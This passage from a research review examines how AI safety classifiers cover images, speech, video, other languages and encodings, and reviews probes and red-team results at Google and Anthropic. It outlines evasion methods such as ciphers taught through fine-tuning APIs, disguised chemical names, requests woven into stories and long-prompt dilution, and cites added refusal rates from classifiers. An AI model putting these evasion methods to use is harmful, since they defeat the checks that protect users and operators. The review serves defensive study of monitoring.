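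This is the strongest support for the inheritance view outside text, but it doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that the model learned "modality-invariant" representations of unsafe content. The version trained without still images was trained on video, whose frames are images. No version was trained on text alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a guard model could learn to recognize a violent photo from text examples alone.

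Training on text examples helps with speech. One of the two audio tests uses written prompts that the researchers converted to speech, and performance on it fell when they left text out of the training. This would fit with the model handling a spoken request largely as the text it contains.

### Spoken requests

Qwen3-Omni did badly on images but averaged 83.6 on audio prompts, compared with 86.0 for GuardReasoner-Omni, which had safety training. Much of the audio test material is text converted to speech, so Qwen3-Omni, which lacked that training, needed little beyond its ability to recognize words and its existing judgment about text.

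Verma and colleagues' results also suggest that clear speech poses little difficulty. Their audio classifier, trained on English examples converted to speech, averaged 93% accuracy on six tests, compared with 92% for their text classifier on the written versions. They compared it only with text classifiers because they knew of no other classifier for harmful audio. Five of the six tests contain only harmful prompts. On the sixth, which also contains harmless ones, accuracy was 82% for speech and 93% for text. The speech classifier may therefore have matched the text classifier's average partly by flagging more prompts.

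GuardReasoner-Omni's results allow another comparison. Its text tests include Aegis 2.0, and its audio tests include an NVIDIA set with exactly the same number of prompts (1,928) and responses (813), which appears to be a spoken version of the same material. If so, the scores measure a coverage gap directly:

| F1 | Prompts, text | Prompts, speech | Responses, text | Responses, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
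| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 80.3 | 82.4 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 86.5 | 80.3 | 85.9 | 80.1 |

The general-purpose model has almost no gap, while the guard model has a gap of about 6 points. Safety training improved the guard model's judgments of text more than of speech, probably because its training data included text from Aegis 2.0 but no spoken version. The two models have different bases, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, safety data in one modality can create a gap between modalities as well as help close one.

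Despite its high audio average, GuardReasoner-Omni scored only 45.4 on MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech, even though its training data included MuTox examples. It scored at least 98 on three of the five audio tests. *OmniGuard* scored 43.7 on the English part of MuTox and GPT-4o scored 38.7. Dangerous requests read aloud by a speech synthesizer are evidently much easier to classify than ordinary toxic speech. The Llama Guard series had a similar weakness with toxic language in text, so the difficulty may not be specific to sound.

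### What a transcript leaves out

An operator can also transcribe speech and give the transcript to a text classifier. This makes all existing text safety data usable, but it discards everything except the words. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists harms that depend on what is discarded, such as sexual sounds, a politician's cloned voice spreading false information, or a child's voice in a sexual conversation.

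Safety knowledge learned from text helps little with risks in the sound itself, because no written example contains, for instance, a child's voice. Kang and colleagues therefore use two classifiers, one for the transcript and one for risky sounds and voices in the audio. Simple rules combine their scores. For example, a rule can block a recording if the scores for a child's voice and for sexual content both exceed their thresholds. An operator can change such a rule without retraining either classifier.

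In a test of general-purpose models on more than 10,000 recordings, an answer counted as correct only if the model identified both the risk in the sound and the risk in the words. On recordings of speech, Gemini 3 was right 36% of the time, GPT-Audio 29% and Qwen3-Omni 25%, compared with 83% for *AudioGuard*. On harmful sounds without speech, Gemini 3 was right 75% of the time and *AudioGuard* 88%.

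These differences probably overstate *AudioGuard*'s advantage, because Kang and colleagues built the test on their own list of risks and kept only the harmful recordings that a transcript-based filter had missed. On the NVIDIA audio set, *AudioGuard* led Gemini 3 by only about a point.

The paper's figures also conflict. On one set of recordings, *AudioGuard* identified the sound correctly in 79% of cases but got both the sound and the words right in 89%, which is impossible if both figures cover the same items. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, but the weakness they suggest is plausible, because a model can understand every word of a recording without considering whose voice it is.

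### Video

Video adds the order of events. In a tutorial on assembling a weapon, each frame may show only ordinary parts and tools. Guard models for images can't follow such a sequence if they judge frames separately, but they still catch a fair amount. Zhu and colleagues ran GuardReasoner-VL, which had no video in its training, on 16 frames from each video and counted the video as harmful if the model flagged any frame. Its average F1 was 69.0, compared with 81.2 for GuardReasoner-Omni:

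| F1 on prompts | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|
| XD-Violence | 86.3 | 95.9 |
| UCF-Crime | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| FVC | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| VA-SafetyBench, video with text | 79.5 | 91.4 |
| SafeSora, video with text | 43.2 | 57.9 |

Safety training on images therefore transfers considerably to video, most clearly for violence visible in a single frame. XD-Violence, UCF-Crime and SafeSora also supplied training data for the newer model, so FVC and VA-SafetyBench are fairer tests of what video training adds. The 7B model gained 6 points on FVC and 12 on VA-SafetyBench. The 3B model gained almost 10 on FVC but lost a point on VA-SafetyBench, so the benefit isn't consistent.

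The unmodified Qwen3-Omni scored 0.0 on UCF-Crime and 0.3 on XD-Violence, so it flagged almost none of the harmful videos. It scored 69.9 on VA-SafetyBench, where text accompanies the video. As with images, it seems to have detected harmful requests from the user rather than harm in the footage. Specialized systems for detecting unusual events in video, such as HolmesVAU, do about as well as GuardReasoner-Omni on XD-Violence but can't process an accompanying question.

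### Harm from combined inputs

Nemotron 3.5 reached an accuracy of 0.89 on VLGuard but only 0.55 on MM-SafetyBench, where the image makes a typed question harmful. Its F1 on MM-SafetyBench was higher, at 0.71, but that is what a recall of 0.55 gives if every item is harmful. In that case accuracy equals recall, so the model missed about 45% of the requests.

The same calculation gives a recall of about 32% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, the figure Verma and colleagues also found, and 44% for Llama Guard 4. Guard models are improving at this task, but the best of these three still misses almost half of the cases it should flag.

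*OMNIGUARD* caught nearly 100% of the same benchmark, but this doesn't establish that it is the better classifier. Singh and colleagues found that Nemotron 3.5 flags 3% of harmless images in exam-style questions, 6% in documents and 0.1% in science diagrams. *OMNIGUARD* reports no such rates for images. A classifier that flags most unusual combinations of image and text would do very well on MM-SafetyBench but would flag too much harmless material to be useful in an office.

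Some of Nemotron's misses may be due to the style of the test images. Singh and colleagues say MM-SafetyBench relies heavily on synthetic, often blurry images, while 99% of the images their annotators labelled for training were real photos or text on a plain background. Nemotron might score higher on a test with real photos.

How a guard model is trained may matter more for combined harm than for other kinds. *OmniGuard* compared training on labels alone with training on labels and written explanations. Explanations added only 1 to 2 points of F1 in each separate modality. On two of three tests with combined inputs, however, training on labels alone made the model worse than its unmodified base, while training with explanations improved it on all three. An explanation of why the rooftop picture and "I want to fly" are unsafe together gives the model a reason it can apply to other combinations,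 which a label alone does not.

### Categories without image coverage

A classifier can also cover a modality for some kinds of harm but not others. When OpenAI launched its GPT-4o-based moderation model in September 2024, the model checked images in only six of 13 categories: sexual content, two categories of violence and three of self-harm. The company said it was working on more. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) and its current guide, *Moderation*, list the same six.

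The service still scores hate, harassment, sexual content involving minors and advice on illegal acts only for text input. If a developer submits an image with no accompanying text, it returns a score of 0 in these categories. For example, a photo of a note asking how to poison someone would score 0 for advice on illegal acts.

The base model is unlikely to be the obstacle, since GPT-4o can read text in images. OpenAI doesn't explain the limit. It may lack enough labelled images to set reliable scores in the other categories, or it may have chosen to put its effort elsewhere. More than half the categories still had no image coverage about 20 months after the move to a multimodal base model. The accuracy figures in the June document cover only text, so they don't show how accurately the service classifies images in the six supported categories. The service doesn't classify audio.

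### Images and speech in other languages

Few published results test a change of modality and a change of language together. Singh and colleagues trained Nemotron 3.5 on image prompts translated from English into its other supported languages, but they report image scores and language scores separately. They cite MSTS, a safety test suite for models with vision, as evidence that a multilingual gap remains for images. Translating the typed prompt doesn't translate writing in the picture, so this training may not help much with a photographed note in Hindi.

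For speech, Kang and colleagues translated their test material into 17 languages and synthesized it with the same voices, but they report results by language only for the classifier that reads transcripts. After safety training in English alone, that classifier scored higher than its unmodified base model in all 17 languages. This is further evidence that safety training transfers between languages in text, but transcription errors would also affect a complete system, and they are likely to be more common in low-resource languages. MuTox contains speech in many languages, but *OmniGuard* uses only the English part, and Zhu and colleagues report a single score.

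The combined gap for language and modality could be the sum of the two separate gaps, or it could be larger. For example, a model may read a clear English sign and understand typed Amharic but fail to read a handwritten Amharic note. Neither an English image test nor an Amharic text test would reveal that failure.

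## Can a classifier keep up with every encoding and format the guarded model can read?

There are about 7,000 languages, but the number of possible encodings has no limit, so no safety dataset can include an example of every one. Shuffling the 26 letters of the alphabet gives about 4 × 10²⁶ substitution codes. Users can also scatter a request across a long document, put it inside a program, or agree with the model on private meanings for ordinary words.

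Many of these forms are harmless because the guarded model can't decode them either. So the long-tail view holds only if there will always be forms that the guarded model can read and its classifier can't.

### Mismatched generalization

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt named the underlying problem "mismatched generalization" in their analysis of why the safety training of chat models fails. According to the summary in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), a model learns its general abilities from extensive data, so they carry over to unusual inputs. Safety training uses much less data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it. As a result, the model's abilities still work on unfamiliar inputs, but its safeguards don't.

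A separate guard model may miss a harmful message because its base model can't decode something that the guarded model can. It may also decode the message but fail to recognize the harm, because its safety data is narrower than its pretraining. A stronger base model helps with decoding, but not necessarily with recognizing harm.

Progress in the guarded model widens the coverage gap. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, found that the gap between how well a model reasons in plain text and in an encoding shrinks as the model gets larger. They also had to drop two encodings based on real encryption, because Llama 3.1 70B couldn't produce harmful answers in them even after training. They expect future models to learn more sophisticated encodings. If an operator upgrades the guarded model but keeps the old guard model, some encodings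 that were harmless become dangerous, even though the guard model's test scores haven't changed.

For now, disguising a request usually makes the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a report from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in plain text, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that fragment the request and disguise the answer. Guessing would get about 25%, so the 32.3% score is only slightly better than chance. But the loss of accuracy differed widely between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues think attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

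### What the impossibility proofs establish

Theoretical work supports the long-tail view. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a fixed amount of computation to unlock. An attacker locks a harmful request and hides the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The guarded model can do enough computation to unlock the request, but the faster filter can't, and if the puzzle is secure, the filter can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

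The assumption about speed is realistic, since operators want a guard model that costs much less to run than the model it guards. The assumption about the guarded model is less realistic. The theorem shows that a model with this weakness can exist, but Ball and colleagues grant that the one they construct may be contrived. Ordinary chat models don't solve cryptographic puzzles while reading a prompt. An AI agent that can run code comes closer, because it can unlock anything a program can. But the program then returns the request to the agent as plain text, which the operator can also check.

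The other result comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) by Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at the US standards agency NIST. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of systems with a finite number of rules. According to NIST's summary, it shows that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. However, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompts that succeed.

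Both results make it implausible that classifiers will ever cover every encoding and format the guarded model can read. Only measurements can show how many working attacks remain, how hard they are to find, and how useful the answers would be.

### Encodings and code formats in *OMNIGUARD*'s tests

Verma and colleagues report that their activation classifier averaged 86.2% accuracy on 53 natural languages and 73.1% on 20 encodings. Most separate guard models did far worse on the encodings. PolyGuard scored 94.5% in high-resource languages and 79.2% in low-resource ones, but only 21.3% on encodings. Training on safety data in 17 languages apparently helped PolyGuard with other languages but hardly at all with encodings.

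Most items in these tests are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would score about 86%, and one that flagged nothing would score about 14%. Nine of the eleven guard models scored between 14% and 25% on encodings, so they marked nearly every encoded message as safe.

*OMNIGUARD*'s 73.1% falls between the two extremes, and it could come from recognizing harm in encoded messages or from flagging most messages that look strange. Its training data included eight of the 20 encodings. Eight of the other 12 were shifted alphabets that differed from the training ones only in the size or direction of the shift. The result is therefore fair evidence of generalization within a family of encodings, but weaker evidence of generalization to new families.

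The classifier caught at least 98.8% of harmful requests written in images when the text was rotated, mirrored or disguised in either of two other ways, but only 0.4% when the text was in base64, a standard encoding for computer data. VLMGuard, which had trained on the same examples, caught 0.2% of the base64 requests. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 98.8% of them, but in the same study it missed most of the harmful requests that paired an image with an innocent-looking question. It probably did not decode the base64 text. It may have reacted to the unusual format, which is enough for a high score when every item is harmful.

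Verma and colleagues also tested how fast the classifier can adapt by placing harmful requests and harmless text inside short Python programs, in three formats. A version of *OMNIGUARD* trained only on plain English started at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. After fewer than five examples in the new format, it came close to 100%. Other guard models received the same examples as part of their instructions and improved slowly. The comparison leaves out guard models that already scored 90% or more, which had probably trained on similar attacks.

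The speed is impressive, but the task may have been easier than it seems. The harmful items were instructions from one dataset and the harmless ones were online comments from another, so a classifier might need only a handful of examples to learn to tell instructions from comments. Harmless instructions in the same code formats would make a better test.

### Does harm detection follow comprehension?

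The long-tail view may not apply to activation classifiers, which work from the guarded model's own activations and so can't fall behind it in comprehension. If the model can decode a message, the meaning should appear in its activations, while a message it can't decode leaves little to detect and poses little risk.

The correlation that Verma and colleagues found between harm detection and Llama's ability to judge film reviews fits this argument. They also accept that their classifier may fail on inputs the underlying model doesn't understand. In some exceptions, the classifier detected harm fairly well although Llama judged reviews at close to chance, perhaps because spotting a dangerous topic takes less understanding. But the classifier may also flag unreadable text in general, which would raise its score on these tests because most of their inputs are harmful.

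In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test because they changed the model's comprehension without changing the classifier. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, to detect dangerous conversations about biological and chemical weapons. Its training data contained only ordinary text. When they rewrote the test conversations in five encodings that Llama couldn't read, the probe's AUROC fell from 99.9% on plain text to about 60%, close to guessing.

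Next they fine-tuned Llama to use the encodings, without retraining the probe, and the probe's AUROC rose to 98.85%. This is strong evidence that comprehension improves detection, at least for this model and this kind of harm. The remaining difference still matters, because a harmful conversation was more than ten times as likely to score below a harmless one in the encodings (about 1.15%) as in plain text (0.1%).

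Youstra and colleagues studied the same danger in a more realistic setting. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and an attacker can use this service to teach the model an encoding that the developer's filters don't recognize. The researchers did this to copies of Llama 3.1 70B with seven encodings. Five produce text that is visibly in code, and the other two produce text that looks like ordinary writing. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each method caught:

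| Method | Visible codes | Ordinary-looking text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
| A Claude model told to reject encoded messages | 100% | 46% and 81% |
| The fine-tuned Llama, judging the request itself | over 99% | 87% and 89% |
| Probe on the fine-tuned Llama | 97–100% | 99–100% |

Claude could reject visibly encoded text without decoding it. That approach didn't help when the encoded text looked ordinary, and Claude missed 54% of the requests in one such encoding and 19% in the other. The fine-tuned Llama could read every encoding but still missed more than a tenth of those requests when asked to judge them, so a classifier needs more than the ability to read an encoding.

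Youstra and colleagues had trained the probe on some of the encodings. When they trained it only on plain text, it did poorly on encoded messages. Adding a single family of encodings to the training data improved it sharply, and each further family helped a little more. The probe from He and colleagues needed no encoded examples, but it read all layers across the whole conversation, while Youstra and colleagues read one layer at the last token of the message. A probe with less information may need encoded examples to separate a message's meaning from its form.

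The benefit from one family of encodings resembles NVIDIA's result with languages, in which safety data in four varied languages did nearly as well as data in twelve. A few different forms may be enough for a classifier to learn to ignore the form. If so, the vast number of possible encodings is less of a problem, because the classifier needs examples from only a few families. For example, Youstra and colleagues' probe was trained on two shuffled alphabets and caught 97% of harmful requests written in a third shuffled alphabet.

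### Small guard models and large guarded models

Separate guard models can't use the guarded model's comprehension, and most are much smaller than the model they guard. Open guard models typically have 0.6 to 12 billion parameters. The largest Qwen3Guard has 8 billion, but the Qwen team used models with up to 235 billion to label its training data, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Some guard models are larger, such as ShieldGemma 27B and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, but in the earlier results these weren't reliably better than their smaller versions.

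The main reason for the difference is cost. A language model performs about two calculations per parameter for every token, so an 8B guard model needs about 16 billion. The 235B Qwen3 model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about 44 billion. A guard model with about a thirtieth of the parameters would add more than a third to the computation if it read every token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that monitoring all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost.

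Anthropic's first system of this type, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 more refusals per million requests.

Delay is also a constraint, because the user waits while a guard model checks the prompt. In Verma and colleagues' test on a single graphics card, Llama Guard 3 took 87 seconds to check 520 prompts, and PolyGuard took 410 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds per prompt. *OMNIGUARD* took 0.04 seconds for all 520, not counting the computation that the guarded model does anyway.

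### Decoding first, checking replies and retraining

An operator could keep a small guard model and convert each message to plain text before checking it. An ordinary program can decode standard encodings with very little computation. The program won't work when the attacker and the guarded model have set up a code during the conversation, or when the request exists only as fragments for the model to assemble. The operator could instead have a language model restate each message plainly, but that model would have to read as many forms as the guarded model, which would bring back the computation that a small guard saves.

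Ball and colleagues extend their theory to filters that rewrite prompts. A harmful message can get through if it survives every edit the filter may make, much as a good watermark survives editing. Like their main result, this one is limited because it depends on a specially constructed model.

Checking the response as well should help more. If a user encodes a request and the model answers in plain English, the guard model can catch the answer, so attackers also ask for disguised answers. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the response. Attackers got past it by having the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, which made the response look innocent without the prompt.

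Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt. People hired to attack the earlier system had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. Against the new one, they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. The difference could be chance, since the old rate would have produced only about four in that many attempts. The only attack on the new classifier that worked on all the target questions took 100 hours to find, while the four found against the earlier system took an average of 27 hours. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair.

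The most natural response to an endless supply of new encodings and formats is to retrain the classifier, which fits the continuous monitoring and updating that NIST draws from Vassilev's proof. The results with code formats suggest that a small classifier on top of a strong model may need only a few examples to learn a new form. But the classifier will keep missing that form until someone notices it, and the attacker who invented it has no reason to reveal it. Because fast retraining helps only after the operator discovers an attack, it protects better against methods that spread widely than against a single careful attacker.

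### Activation classifiers at Google and Anthropic

Both Google and Anthropic have moved activation classifiers towards everyday use. Kramár and colleagues built theirs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings guided the deployment of such probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with several kinds of attack. For comparison, they also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash written instructions to classify the same prompts. The table gives the share of attacks that each classifier missed:

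| Attacks missed | Older probe, simple average | Older probe, weighted average | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Very long prompts | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Several turns of conversation | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Requests woven into a story | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |

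The older probes failed on long prompts because they average over all tokens. Some of Google's test prompts surround one harmful request with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, so the request barely changes the average. The selected probe instead averages each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It worked on long prompts even though it was trained only on shorter ones. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

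Searching for the most suspicious passage makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but a related design that caught every long attack also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

The stories are the hardest case for the comprehension argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them so that each harmful request became a natural part of the plot, and an automatic check confirmed that the target model's answer was harmful. The model must therefore have understood the request, yet the probe that read its activations missed 42% of the stories. It also missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. In these formats, the probe has access to the model's comprehension but has failed to learn which activations indicate harm. This is again a problem of safety data and probe design, which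 a better base model won't necessarily solve.

A probe can also pass cases it is unsure about to a larger classifier. When Google's probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues stress that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

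Anthropic's system has a similar structure. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each response and sends suspicious conversations to a guard model based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the outputs of the probe and the guard model. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the guard model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It used 3.5% as much computation as the earlier pair of classifiers.

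In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. One weakness is too few for a precise comparison with the earlier systems, but the saving in computation is clear. An intermediate version, which had two guard models and no probe, gives reason for caution. The hired attackers found no universal method against it either, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

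Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the guard model tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. On its own, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions. An attacker who knows about a probe might write text that keeps its score low. This is an open problem according to He and colleagues, who tested their probe only against fixed attacks.

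Google and Anthropic can use these methods because they run both the guarded model and the classifier. A business that uses a closed model through an API can't access its activations, so it has to rely on the developer's probe or add a separate guard model, which covers only the encodings it can read.
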